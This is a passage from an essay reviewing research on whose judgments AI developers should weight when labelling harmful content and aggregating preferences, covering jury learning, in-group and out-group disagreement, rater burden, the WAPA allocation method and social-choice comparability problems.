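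Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries. These juries had 2.9 times the original rater pool's share of non-White people and 31.5 times its share of non-binary people, and using them changed 14 per cent of the classifications. The model's predictions of individual jurors' scores were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model trained on pooled answers. The changed classifications show that the choice of jury affects the outcome, but not that the new verdicts were better. The method leaves the jury's composition to the developer, who still needs a reason to give some people more seats.

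The method also has a problem of authority, because it predicts raters' answers instead of asking for them. A good prediction may be nearly as useful as the answer if raters only supply evidence, but it is a poor substitute for a person's vote if raters act as a small legislature. This is especially true when she scored 20 comments once and the program now predicts her opinion on millions of others.

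### Keeping dissent through training

Researchers had already begun to model raters separately. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) describes a model that learns each rater's labels as a separate task, and reports that it matched or beat standard models on seven subjective tasks. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) tested this approach on HateXplain, a dataset in which three raters labelled each of 20,148 posts as hate speech, offensive or normal.

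The raters disagreed about nearly half of the posts in the training set. For 43 per cent of the 950 contested posts in the test set, they disagreed only about whether the post was hateful or merely offensive. The raters had also highlighted the words that justified their labels, and in 58 per cent of the pairs who disagreed on this question, the two raters' highlighted words overlapped by more than half. They had apparently noticed the same words but judged them differently, so carelessness is unlikely to explain most of these disagreements.

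Muhumuza and colleagues trained one model on the majority labels, another on the proportions of raters choosing each label, and a third with a separate output for each of 106 raters. All three were right at least 80 per cent of the time on posts where the raters had agreed, but only 55 to 58 per cent on contested posts. The third model did worst on these, though it was less confident in its mistakes.

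Accuracy is an awkward measure for contested posts if the "right" answer is the label with the most votes. A more informative figure is the share of each model's predictions on these posts that matched a dissenting rater's label, which was only about 30 per cent. The third model averages its 106 outputs to reach a verdict, so it pools the raters again at the last step. Jury learning would let a developer choose different weights at that step, but HateXplain does not record which groups its raters belong to. Muhumuza and colleagues therefore want developers to recruit raters from the communities that posts target, and to replace the choice between "hateful" and "offensive" with a graded scale.

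Training a separate output for every rater also takes a lot of computation. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) proposes grouping raters who tend to agree and modelling each cluster, and reports better results than either majority labels or separate models for individuals. This may preserve a minority opinion with less computation, but the clusters may not match the group that a post attacks, so a developer who wants to give priority to the people affected still has to identify them.

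### Predicting what the targets would say

Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, automated that step. They worried that a person choosing a jury might not recognise whom a comment targets, or might pick jurors who confirm his own opinion. Their system uses one model to identify the groups that a comment could harm and another to predict, from raters' characteristics, how members of those groups would score it. If the predicted scores differ from the majority's, the company can treat the majority label as doubtful or send the comment to a human moderator.

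On a scale from 0 to 4, the system's predictions of the target group's average score were off by 0.59 points, 22 per cent less than the 0.76 points for a model given no information about the raters. The system was also 28 per cent better at predicting how much members of the target group would disagree, which helps a company avoid treating the group's average as everyone's opinion.

The system is weaker at identifying which group a comment targets. In a check of 100 comments, it identified exactly the right groups in 58 per cent and got at least a partial match in 81 per cent. A third of the groups it missed were racial. When the system misses a group, that group's members get no extra say, and this seems most likely to happen with coded insults that outsiders also miss. Comments that set two groups against each other are also difficult because members of both could claim to be the target.

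Predictions can also be inaccurate for the people they are supposed to help. The average error was above 1.24 points for transgender raters but below 0.66 for Native American raters. It was also high for people with doctorates, so the system was not simply worse for disadvantaged groups. Fleisig and colleagues warn that such predictions could become a form of tokenism, and recommend using them to decide when to ask members of a community, not to replace asking them.

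To find the right people, a company has to ask raters about themselves, and some will not want to disclose their sexuality or religion. Fleisig and colleagues found that they could predict a rater's individual scores about as well from her race, the social media she used and whether she thought toxic posts were a problem as from a full demographic profile. A company can therefore predict scores with fewer intrusive questions, but it still needs to know who is Muslim or gay if it wants to recruit members of those groups.

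### When outsiders see more harm

In real disagreements, most other people often see harm that the minority does not, the reverse of the running example. For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) collected about 40,000 labels from 828 raters in the United States on 6,822 posts about eight groups: Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQ+, Mexican and Muslim people, and women. Three in-group and three out-group raters scored each post from 1 to 5 for how toxic it would be to the group it concerned, and scores above 3 counted as toxic.

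In-group and out-group raters disagreed on 27.5 per cent of the posts. Out-group raters saw harm where in-group raters saw none more often than they missed harm that in-group raters saw, particularly in posts about women and about Jewish, Black and LGBTQ+ people. The pattern was reversed for posts about Asian people, and the two kinds of disagreement were more evenly balanced for posts about Latino, Mexican and Muslim people.

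Giving more weight to the affected group would therefore make moderation stricter for posts about Asian people and more lenient for posts about women. Leaving more posts up can benefit the group itself, since some of the posts that outsiders misjudge may be its members' own speech. Suvarna and colleagues mention reclaimed slurs, and Fleisig and colleagues cite an experiment in which raters were less likely to find African-American English offensive when they knew what dialect it was or that the writer was probably Black.

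These results also show that two suggestions from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, selecting the most directly affected raters and deferring to the strongest objection, can conflict. Suppose in-group raters score a post 2, 2 and 3, and out-group raters score it 4, 4 and 5. The average of all six is 3.3, so pooling labels the post toxic, as does deferring to the strongest objection. The in-group average is 2.3, so a company that listens to the people affected would leave the post up. Deferring to the strongest objection can only make moderation stricter, and it lets an out-group rater who is outraged on the in-group's behalf overrule the in-group.

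Part of the gap may come from how people imagine others' reactions. In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) asked 637 raters of varied age, sex and ethnicity about 1,000 AI-generated images. The raters consistently thought others would find the images more harmful than they did themselves, though the size of the difference varied between groups. Out-group raters in the *ModelCitizens* study were also judging harm to other people, so the same tendency could have inflated their scores. A company could check this by asking raters both how harmful they find the content and how harmful they think others would find it, as Wang and colleagues did. It could also record which answer it uses.

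The size of the disagreement may be different on real platforms, because the posts came from a collection of machine-written text. About 4,300 of the 6,822 were existing posts with an invented conversation added around them. On average, the added conversation led outsiders to miss more harm, but it reduced overall disagreement about posts concerning Asian and Black people. Whom to ask and how much of a conversation to show them are therefore connected decisions.

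Suvarna and colleagues also trained the same language model on different sets of labels and tested it on 669 new posts, using the in-group verdict as the correct answer.

| Labels used in training | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| None | 64.3% |
| Out-group only | 72.3% |
| Majority vote of both groups | 74.9% |
| In-group only | 75.2% |

The last two rows differ by about two posts, far too few to show that in-group labels alone are better. Even out-group labels and the majority vote differ by only about 17 posts. Unlike ordinary pools, the mixed set already had as many in-group as out-group raters. In this test, including enough in-group raters seems to have mattered more than excluding everyone else.

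### Disagreement within groups

Recruiting by group works well only if members of a group judge alike, or if the company recruits enough of them to capture their differences. In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 Americans rate 150 requests to an AI system for harm on a scale from 0 to 100. People with more experience of online abuse gave higher ratings, as did frequent users of social media. Men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. Race, income, religiosity and sexual orientation had no clear effect on their own, although race and sexual orientation affected how strongly people reacted to risks to children.

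All these traits together explained only 2.3 per cent of the variation in ratings, or 6.9 per cent when the analysis let each trait's effect depend on the others. Features of the requests explained 27 per cent. A person's own past ratings helped much more. Given 100 of a rater's answers, the language model GPT-4.1 predicted her other answers with an average error of about 20 points, compared with about 25 when it was given the group's average ratings instead. Most of the requests did not attack a social group, so the results are little evidence of whether Muslims judge posts about Muslims differently. But they suggest that for general questions of harm, a developer would learn more by asking raters about their experience of abuse than by balancing the pool by race alone.

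The effect of a rater's background also depends on what she is reading. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) analysed more than 200,000 labels from four datasets of harmful language. In two of the datasets, no characteristic of the raters had a reliable effect on its own. In another, women seemed to give higher scores than men to posts containing slurs related to prostitution. When the researchers divided that dataset's raters into two halves with similar backgrounds, only about half of the effects appeared in both. Two groups of raters can therefore look equally representative and still judge differently. The researchers advise developers to collect extra labels where they are most needed, for example from many women of different backgrounds when a post contains a slur against women.

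The number of people needed depends on how divided the group is. If 60 per cent of a group would call a post harmful, a panel of three random members would reach the opposite verdict 35 per cent of the time, and a panel of 21 would do so 17 per cent of the time. In *Are we chasing ghosts?*, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026) examined how many raters a researcher needs to tell whether a disagreement follows group lines. In two datasets with about five raters per comment, some disagreements persisted however they grouped the raters. They found little benefit from going beyond 20 raters per comment.

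They also warn against adding up labels from different comments to make up for small panels. If men find one comment toxic and women find another toxic, the totals for each sex can match even though men and women disagreed on both comments. In two of the four datasets they studied, members of one sex disagreed among themselves more than random groups of the same size did, and members of the other disagreed less, which a single average for "women" or "men" would conceal.

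With twenty raters per comment, the dataset that Gordon and colleagues used would grow from about 540,000 labels to more than two million. Few companies will pay for that on every item, so they have to decide which items should get extra labels and who should provide them.

### The burden on affected raters

Requiring labels from the minority can burden its members as well as raise expenses. Suppose a company has 1,000 posts about the minority and wants five labels on each from its pool of 100 raters, ten of whom belong to the minority. If it assigns the posts at random, each rater reads an average of 50. If it requires three of the five labels to come from minority members, each of them reads 300 posts on average and everyone else reads about 22, so the people the posts attack do most of the reading.

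Muhumuza and colleagues, who recommend recruiting from targeted communities, acknowledge that repeated exposure to slurs and threats is a psychological burden. Even a mixed group of raters can find such work distressing. In the image study by Wang and colleagues, fear was the emotion raters mentioned most often in their comments. Disclosing one's identity may also be dangerous. Fleisig and colleagues point out that raters whose country persecutes their group may not be able to identify themselves safely, and that detailed profiles can make supposedly anonymous people recognisable.

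Muhumuza and colleagues regard fair pay, voluntary participation, clear warnings and mental health support as minimum conditions. Suvarna and colleagues met several of these. They paid at least $16 an hour for sessions of about 25 to 28 minutes, warned raters about the content, gave them a guide to mental health resources and collected no names. A university ethics board also reviewed the study. None of this shows whether the raters were distressed, or how the same work would affect someone who did it every day.

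Voluntary participation can bias the data. If the people most hurt by abusive posts leave first, the in-group raters who remain will be those least troubled by the posts, and their answers will understate the harm. A company can reduce this problem by limiting how many abusive posts each person reads, though it will then need to recruit more people from the group. It can also use a model like the one from Fleisig and colleagues to find posts on which insiders and outsiders probably differ, and send only those to in-group raters. That would spare them many posts, but they would never see the ones on which the model wrongly predicted agreement.

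### Dividing a fixed number of labels

A company with money for 1,000 labels could divide them in proportion to population, with 900 from the majority and 100 from the minority. If 20 per cent of the majority and 80 per cent of the minority would choose "harmful", the standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of the estimated share is 1.3 percentage points for the majority and 4 for the minority. With 500 labels from each group, it is 1.8 points for both. The equal division follows the logic of maximin, since it makes the less accurate of the two estimates as accurate as possible.

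Collecting more labels from a group does not by itself give the group more say. With the extra 400 labels, the company can estimate the minority's views more precisely. The labels increase the minority's influence only if the company counts every label equally when it combines them, which in effect gives the two groups equal weight. To get better information without changing either group's weight, the company can count each minority label for less.

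*Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applies the prioritarian formula directly to a labelling budget. Its method, Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition (WAPA), deals with preferences between pairs of language model responses, although a developer could use it for judgments of harm. An AI system predicts each person's choice from a written profile. The developer can pay for human answers to only some of the comparisons and uses the AI's predictions as labels for the rest.

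WAPA gives each person a utility U, which measures how accurately the training data represents her:

U = 1 − average squared error of the labels

If the AI gives a 70 per cent chance to the response that she in fact prefers, the error is 0.3 and the squared error is 0.09. A comparison that she has answered herself has no error. The developer chooses which labels to buy so as to make this sum as large as possible:

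J = w₁(U₁ + 0.5)^ρ / ρ + … + w_N(U_N + 0.5)^ρ / ρ

This is a weighted version of the Atkinson sum, with ρ = 1 − ε. At ρ = 1 with equal weights, the developer maximises average accuracy. Ding and colleagues also tested ρ = −5, which corresponds to a priority parameter of 6. They chose the constant 0.5, which, like the zero points discussed earlier, affects how much priority a given ρ produces.

The two priorities enter the formula separately. The exponent ρ favours people the data currently represents badly, and this priority fades as their labels improve. The weights w favour a group the developer chooses, however well the data represents it. For example, the developer of an educational assistant might give extra weight to students who want guided practice instead of quick answers.

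The procedure is greedy, which means that it takes the best single step each time. It buys the label that would raise J the most, updates that person's utility and repeats until the money runs out. The value of one label is approximately proportional to

expected reduction in error × w × (U + 0.5)^(ρ − 1)

Suppose Dev, whose dialect few other raters speak, has a utility of 0.7, and Ben, the shopkeeper whose address appears in a post, has a utility of 0.9. Suppose also that a label from either would remove the same amount of error. At ρ = −5, the exponent is −6, so Dev's label counts (1.4/1.2)⁶ times as much as Ben's, or about 2.5 times, and the program selects Dev. Without the constant of 0.5 added to each utility, the ratio would be about 4.5.

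If the developer makes threatened shopkeepers a priority group and doubles their weight, Dev's advantage falls to about 1.26. He still comes first until his utility reaches about 0.75, and then the next label comes from Ben.

Ding and colleagues prove that this greedy procedure finds the best overall combination for the estimated objective, as long as the models' predictions stay fixed. Greedy procedures often miss the best combination, but this one finds it because a label from one person doesn't change the value of a label from anyone else, and each further label from the same person adds less than the one before.

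They also prove a result about guaranteed minimums. Maximising average accuracy can leave a group below its minimum even when the budget is large enough to meet every group's minimum. But whenever the budget is large enough, some set of fixed group weights leads to an allocation that meets them all. A developer who would rather set minimums than a priority parameter can therefore use the same method with ρ = 1, though she has to find the right weights.

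### Testing the allocation rule

Before buying a label, WAPA estimates how much error it would remove by comparing the AI's prediction with the average prediction of other models. If the AI gives a 90 per cent chance to the first response and the other models give it 30 per cent, the expected squared error is 0.57. If the other models also give it 90 per cent, the expected error is only 0.09. WAPA therefore prioritises comparisons on which the AI is confident and the other models disagree with it.

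In the main experiments, Ding and colleagues collected labels for 20 per cent of the comparisons in four collections of personas, each representing people from one region. They made a random tenth of the personas the priority group. For the African collection, the utilities before any further training were, as percentages:

| Allocation | Average | Worst-represented 10% | Designated group |
|---|---|---|---|
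| No human labels | 81.9 | 77.1 | 81.0 |
| Labels bought at random | 85.5 | 81.8 | 84.9 |
| WAPA, no priorities (ρ = 1, equal weights) | 90.4 | 87.5 | 90.4 |
| WAPA, both priorities (ρ = −5, double weight) | 90.2 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

Choosing informative labels helped everyone. Adding the two priorities helped the designated group by 4 points but left the worst-represented people slightly worse off. Both priorities draw on the same budget. When Ding and colleagues doubled the designated group's weight while keeping ρ at 1, the group received more than a third of the labels, though it made up only a tenth of the personas.

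The exponent had little effect on its own. Moving ρ from 1 to −5 with equal weights raised the utility of the worst-represented tenth by only 0.08 to 0.29 points across the four collections, partly because the utilities started close together. With a constant of 0.5, a label from a group at 77 per cent is worth only about 25 per cent more than one from a group at 82 per cent, even at ρ = −5. The rule without priorities also already tends to collect labels from badly represented people, because that is where there is the most error to remove.

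Ding and colleagues then trained language models on the resulting data. With human labels for 20 per cent of comparisons and both priorities in place, the models recovered 75 to 86 per cent of the gap in average utility between training only on AI labels and training only on true labels. The best competing method recovered 50 to 59 per cent, though WAPA's lead over it was at most about half a percentage point of utility. The choice of priorities mattered even less, since in the two collections where they compared four settings, no measure of utility for the personas in the training data varied by more than 0.13 points. The experiments give good evidence for choosing labels by how much the model would learn from them, but hardly any evidence that the prioritarian part of the formula changes whom the finished system serves.

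They also involved no real raters giving their own views. The personas and their preferences were synthetic, and "buying" a label meant revealing an answer already in the dataset. Thirteen people ranked some of the trained models' responses, but they judged whether the responses suited an invented persona, not themselves. Real people get tired, contradict themselves and refuse to answer. In practice, a designated group would also not be a random tenth of the population.

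A more basic difficulty is that WAPA relies on models to estimate where models are wrong. Suppose every model predicts a 90 per cent chance that Dev prefers one response, but Dev prefers the other. The true squared error is 0.81, but WAPA estimates it at 0.09 and spends the money elsewhere. Errors that all the models share are probably most common for people who appear rarely in their training data, and these are the people the exponent is supposed to help. A developer could spend part of the budget on randomly chosen comparisons from each group and use the answers to check whether the estimated utilities are too high.

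The rule also treats every label as equally burdensome, which is reasonable when raters choose between two harmless replies but not when they read threats against their own community. One could divide the value of each label by the burden of obtaining it, including the burden on the person who provides it. If reading a threat is twice as burdensome for Ben as for someone outside his group, his label would have to be twice as valuable for the program to select him. Someone would still have to decide how large that burden is, and the raters who bear it are best placed to judge.

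## Putting different people's scores on one scale

After a company collects its raters' answers, it has to combine them. To favour the worse off, it must know whether one person fares worse than another, and the answers alone rarely show this.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) compare two responses in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. One is worth 2 units to everyone, while the other is worth 3 units to half the people and 1 unit to the rest. The totals are equal, but egalitarian rules rank the first response higher. If each rater makes only one comparison, a developer can't apply such a rule, because a population that is indifferent between two responses produces the same even split as one with strong opposing preferences. Two comparisons per rater can be enough to tell these populations apart, given some assumptions about the structure of preferences. Even then, the developer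 has to decide how one person's units relate to another's.

### What each rule requires

Economists distinguish between comparing people's levels of welfare (Ana is worse off than Ben under option A) and comparing differences (Ana would gain more from a switch than Ben would lose). Sen (1977) pointed out in *On Weights and Measures* that principles for judging welfare also limit the information such judgments can use.

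*Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* (Roberts 2006) reviews the main results. If only differences in scores can be compared between people, the rules that satisfy some standard conditions are sums of people's scores with fixed weights. If only levels can be compared, the rule has to go by the score of whoever is at a fixed position in the ranking from worst off to best off. Adding a mild concern for equity makes that the worst-off position, which gives maximin.

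A prioritarian sum requires comparisons of both levels and differences in well-being between people, but it also requires further information. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, report that when only levels and differences are meaningful, the plain sum is the only rule that satisfies Anonymity, Separability and Continuity and counts any gain to someone as an improvement when nobody loses.

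An example from Roberts shows why. Suppose a rule treats the levels (10, 10) and (8, 14) as equally good. Stretching or shrinking everyone's scores around 10 changes no comparison of levels or differences, so the rule must also treat (9, 12) and (6, 18) as equal to (10, 10). An Atkinson sum with ε at about 2.5 ranks the first two as equal, but puts (9, 12) above them and (6, 18) below. The Atkinson sum therefore needs a shared zero point, which makes it meaningful to say that one person is twice as well off as another. Another prioritarian formula, the Kolm–Pollak sum, uses g(w) = −e^(−γw), where γ sets the strength of priority. It works without a shared zero but needs a fixed unit.

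| Rule | What must be comparable between people |
|---|---|
| Sum with fixed weights | Differences |
| Maximin and leximin | Levels |
| Rank-weighted sum | Levels and differences |
| Atkinson sum | Levels and differences, with a shared zero |
| Kolm–Pollak sum | Levels and differences, with a fixed unit |

### What choices leave open

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the gap between two scores. A developer who fits it to each rater separately can therefore add any fixed number to all of one rater's scores without changing the predictions about that rater. In this example, the developer subtracts 1 from both of Ana's scores.

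| | Option A (Ana, Ben) | Option B (Ana, Ben) | Maximin picks | Plain sum picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 3, 1 | 1.5, 2 | B | A, by 4 to 3.5 |
| Ana's scores minus 1 | 2, 1 | 0.5, 2 | A | A, by 3 to 2.5 |

In both rows, the formula predicts that Ana chooses A 82 per cent of the time and Ben chooses B 73 per cent of the time. The developer can't tell from the data which row is right, but the choice between A and B depends on it under both maximin and an Atkinson sum with ε = 2. In a Kolm–Pollak sum with γ = 1, subtracting 1 from Ana's scores has the same effect as multiplying her weight by about 2.7, so a developer who picks the constant also decides how much Ana counts.

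Software usually sets the constant by convention. For instance, *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025) takes the exponentials of the scores and rescales them to add up to 1. This is harmless when the aim is a single ranking of proposals. But if a developer did it separately for Ana and Ben, maximin would pick A. Whenever two people disagree about two options, this convention makes maximin, like the plain sum, pick the option preferred by the person with the larger gap between their scores, regardless of who is worse off.

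The plain sum also has a weakness, because the unit of each person's scale depends on how consistently they answer. Suppose Ben cares no more than before but answers more consistently, choosing B 88 per cent of the time. His fitted gap doubles from 1 to 2, and B now has the higher sum. A large gap can therefore mean that someone has a lot at stake or only that they answer consistently.

### Four remedies

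One remedy is for the developer to include a common anchor in everyone's comparisons, such as the assistant giving no reply, and set its score to zero for each person. If "no reply" comes out at 1 on Ana's original scale and 0 on Ben's, the second row of the table is the right one. This assumes that getting no reply is equally bad for both of them. If Ana relies on the assistant to deal with her doctors and Ben uses it to write birthday cards, setting both scores to zero hides the difference that a prioritarian wants to find.

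A developer can instead rescale each person's scores so that her worst option is 0 and her best is 1. This assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake. With only two options, adding the rescaled scores is the same as counting votes, so in the earlier example of voting by self-interest, the post about the minority stays up.

Rescaling also makes the result depend on which options are available. Nebel (2021), in *Utils and Shmutils*, considers a related method that sets zero at the lowest level anyone reaches under any option. Suppose Ann and Bob are equally badly off, and we can either give each of them 1 unit or give Bob 3. With ε = 0.5, the levels (1, 1) beat (0, 3). If we add a third option that nobody would choose, which leaves both of them 100 units worse off than they are now, the levels for the first two options become (101, 101) and (100, 103), and giving Bob 3 units wins instead.

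*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) uses another kind of normalisation, comparing each group's welfare with the best that the group could get from any feasible policy. This is a sensible way to check whether a system neglects a group it could serve well, but it is less suitable for identifying the worst off. A group with no good options can get close to its best feasible welfare and still be very badly off.

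Rating scales with described points rely more on the raters to make their scores comparable. A company might define 0 as "no harm", 50 as "would upset most people it is about" and 100 as "would make them fear for their safety". This assumes that raters understand the descriptions in the same way. On ordinary scales, people use the numbers very differently. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) gave each rater her own baseline and slope for converting a reward model's score into her ratings. Compared with one conversion for everyone, this reduced the error in predicting ratings by 8.6 per cent in a dataset of 1,394 people, and by 9.7 per cent for harm ratings from the *PLURIHARMS* dataset.

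If Ana's harm ratings are 20 points above everyone else's, she may use the numbers differently, or the content may harm her more. The company can't tell which is true from better predictions. Subtracting the 20 points is right in the first case, but in the second it removes the evidence that she is worse off. The company could ask all raters how much a described incident harmed the same fictional person. If Ana's ratings are 20 points higher there too, the difference more likely comes from how she uses the scale.

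The last remedy is to measure well-being separately from the judgments. Adler and Decancq (2021), in *Well-Being Measurement*, discuss how to construct comparable numbers from people's circumstances and their preferences about those circumstances. One such number is the income that would leave a person as well off as she is now if her health and other circumstances were at some benchmark level. Using it requires choosing the benchmark and assuming that two people with the same figure are equally well off. An overall measure is also a poor guide to the effects of a particular post. On the well-being scale used earlier, Ana is at 20 and Ben at 70, so if the options move each of them by only a few points, maximin would side with Ana however little she had at stake.

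Asking raters who is worse off would not avoid the problem, because their comparisons will conflict. Roberts (1996), in *Objective interpersonal comparisons of utility*, proves that if the comparisons cover only levels and differences, any method of merging them that meets some mild conditions must adopt one person's comparisons and ignore everyone else's.

### Finding the worst-off group

Companies seldom have enough answers to measure each person accurately, so they often look for the worst-off group instead. Suppose that in each of ten groups, 70 per cent of people are satisfied with a system, and the company has 50 labels from each group. The standard error for each group is about 6.5 percentage points. On average, the lowest of ten such estimates falls about 1.5 standard errors below the true figure, so the "worst-off" group will appear to be about 60 per cent satisfied. A company that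 used maximin would then favour a group chosen by chance.

Collecting more data reduces the error only slowly. With 500 labels per group, the lowest estimate is still around 67 per cent on average, and it takes about 5,000 per group to bring that average within one point of the true value. Small groups are the most likely to look badly off by chance. If ten groups are equally well off, but nine have 500 labels each and the tenth has 20, the tenth gets the lowest estimate about 38 per cent of the time.

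One correction is to pull each estimate towards the average. Raj uses a standard formula of this kind for raters' baselines and slopes, and it works for groups too. The group's own estimate gets the weight

τ² / (τ² + V)

and the overall average gets the rest. Here τ² is the variance of the true differences between groups, and V is the square of the group's standard error. If the true differences are typically about 5 points, a group of 50 that scores 60 per cent gets a corrected estimate of about 66.

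The formula adjusts small groups' scores the most, which is a drawback for a prioritarian. A group with 20 labels that scores 50 per cent ends up at about 66 per cent, even if 50 is its true level. Before dismissing a low score from a small group, a company should collect more labels from it. A simple check is to pick the lowest group using half the labels, then measure its satisfaction again with the other half. In the example of ten equal groups, the second measurement would be 70 per cent on average.

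Group labels may be missing or too broad. Raters who do not disclose their religion are in no religious group in the data, so the company can't find out whether they are badly off as a group. Some training methods try to infer groups from the answers instead. Broad labels can hide differences within a group. A group averaging 70 per cent may contain a large subgroup at 80 and another, a quarter of its size, at 30. Demographic labels may also be poor predictors of how people answer. Of six characteristics that Raj tested, only gender had a reliable effect on raters' baselines, and it explained less than 2 per cent of the variation.

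Dividing people into narrower groups makes chance errors larger. If the company splits its 500 labels among 50 groups instead of ten, the lowest group will appear to be at about 36 per cent, even if every group is truly at 70.

People also belong to several groups at once. Suppose a system satisfies 50 per cent of older women and younger men, and 90 per cent of younger women and older men. If these four groups are the same size, the satisfaction rate is 70 per cent for women, men, older people and younger people alike, and the company sees no problem. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* gives guarantees that hold for overlapping groups at the same time, but the developer has to list the groups in advance, and listing "women" and "older people" gives no guarantee for older women.

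### When people cannot rank their own lives

More data will not help if people don't know how well off they are. Burone and Decancq (2026), in *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off*, asked 2,050 Dutch adults to compare their own lives with imaginary ones that had less income but perfect health and social relations. Suppose someone with €1,800 a month prefers her own life to the imaginary one with €900, prefers the imaginary one with €1,350, and answers "don't know" at €1,125. Her well-being then lies between €900 and €1,350 on this scale.

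About 26 per cent of the participants answered "don't know" at some point. They tended to take longer over that answer than over others, which suggests that they found the comparison hard and were not just hurrying through the survey. Burone and Decancq show that, under four conditions, a company that wants a single number for each person has to use

(1 − α) × lowest value + α × highest value

for some α between 0 and 1. The choice of α determines who counts as worst off. If one person's range is €400 to €1,600 and another's is €700 to €750, the first is worse off when α is below about 0.26 and the second when it is above.

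| α | Average monthly income of the bottom tenth | Share who answered "don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | €1,606 | 65% |
| 0.5 | €1,111 | 32% |
| 1 | €1,075 | 20% |

The seemingly cautious choice of using the lowest value mostly selects people who are unsure, and their incomes are not far below the overall average of about €1,800. Fewer than half of the people in the bottom tenth at α = 0 are still there at α = 1. Burone and Decancq conclude that there is no neutral way to choose α, and so no neutral way to identify the worst off when preferences are incomplete.

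That conclusion is convincing for a company that needs a complete ranking, but about 88 per cent of pairs of people have the same order whatever α is. The company could give priority only to people who are in the bottom tenth at both extremes, roughly 90 of the 205 in this survey. This rule would miss some badly off people whose ranges are wide, but nobody could gain priority just by claiming to be unsure.

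Raters can be unsure in the same way. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that raters' answers range from stable preferences to responses with no preference behind them. If a form makes an unsure rater choose between two outputs, she may choose almost at random, and the fitted gap between her scores for them will be close to zero. She then looks like someone who has considered both outputs and finds them equally good. A "don't know" button would let the company distinguish unsure raters from those who see the outputs as equal.

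### Comparisons hidden in pooling

A developer might respond to these difficulties by going back to pooling to avoid comparing people, but pooling compares them too. Training on pooled comparisons approximates the Borda count, which, as Roberts points out, amounts to giving every step in every person's ranking the same value. He offers the defence that a utilitarian who knows only people's rankings has no reason to think one person's step is worth more than another's. But a company that knows Ben's address is on a boycott list does have such a reason.

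The comparison is also unstable. Suppose Ana prefers A to B and Ben prefers B to A, so the Borda count is a tie. If we add a close copy of B that both rank just below it, A gets 2 points from Ana and 0 from Ben, while B gets 1 from Ana and 2 from Ben. B now wins 3 to 2, although neither person has changed their mind about A and B. Halpern and colleagues note that language models produce many near-copies of the same answer, so this could easily happen in practice.

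It is hard to avoid comparing people altogether. Blackorby and Bossert set out a version of the economist Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. It implies that, without such comparisons, no rule can both treat everyone alike and respect unanimity if it ranks each pair of options only by how people fare under those two. The Borda count does both without comparing people, but it also uses their rankings of other options, which is why the copy of B can change the result.

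Rough comparisons are often enough. Sen observed in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability* (1970) that economists had considered only the two extremes, full comparability and none. He later gave the example of Nero, whose gain from the burning of Rome was surely smaller than the combined losses of the other Romans, even if nobody can measure either. Pivato shows in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (2009) that even very weak assumptions about comparability can rule out most options.

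For the post about the minority, the company needs to know only whether each of the ten members has more than 9 times as much at stake as each of the other ninety. If it is confident that the ratio is at least 12, the plain sum favours removal. If it can say only that the ratio is between 5 and 20, it could leave the case undecided or use its best estimate. Roberts prefers a middle course of deciding only when most of the probability lies on one side of 9. If every value from 5 to 20 is equally likely, there is a 73 per cent chance that removal is better. A company that pools the votes is also choosing a ratio of 1, because it treats everyone as having the same amount at stake.

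## Combining judgments that conflict

Even when everyone's scores are on one scale, the result can depend on the rule for combining them. Suppose Ella, Femi and Gus score three outputs, and each score shows how well that person would fare if the system gave that output.

| Output | Ella | Femi | Gus | Sum | Sum of square roots | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 1 | 19 | 7.00 | 1 |
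| B | 8 | 7 | 3 | 18 | 7.21 | 3 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 5 | 17 | 7.14 | 5 |

A ranks first under the plain sum, B under the prioritarian sum with ε = 0.5, and C under maximin. Pooling comparisons would also put A first, because Ella and Femi both like it best and outvote Gus.

Replacing A with B raises Gus's score by 2 points and lowers Ella and Femi's combined score by 3, and replacing B with C does the same. Under the plain sum, neither change is worth making. That rule puts no limit on how much Gus can lose, and A would still win if his score for it were 0.1. Under maximin, both changes are worth making, and they would be even if Ella and Femi lost much more, as long as neither ended up as badly off as Gus had been. The square-root sum favours replacing A with B but not B with C, because 2 points add more to it when Gus starts at 1 than when he starts at 3.

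Stronger priority for the worse off would change the result again. A wins when ε is below about 0.28, B wins between about 0.28 and 0.74, and C wins above that. However, a prioritarian sum never guarantees Gus any particular score. With ε = 0.5, five people who each score A at 9 and B at 8 are enough to outweigh him and make A better than B.

### The power of one low score

Maximin protects Gus however many people are on the other side, but it gives the same power to anyone who enters a low score, for whatever reason. Suppose 100 people all think output D deserves 9 out of 10 and output E deserves 6. One of them reads the scale upside down and enters 2 for D and 5 for E. Maximin picks E, even though everyone prefers D. The sum of the scores still favours D, by 893 to 599.

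Large groups make this worse. If one score in 50 is a mistaken lowest score, a given output has a 10 per cent chance of receiving at least one from a group of five, and an 87 per cent chance from a group of 100. A sincere rater with extreme views can have the same effect. For example, someone who gives the lowest score to every output that mentions religion can block all of those outputs.

Automatically discarding the lowest scores would be a poor way to deal with wrong answers, since those scores may come from the people maximin is meant to protect. A developer could instead ask the people who gave them again, or apply maximin to group averages. In a group of 50, one wrong answer on a scale from 1 to 10 moves the average by at most 0.18 points. But the average can hide a badly off minority within the group, so averaging gives up some protection in exchange for reliability.

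### Choosing consensus statements

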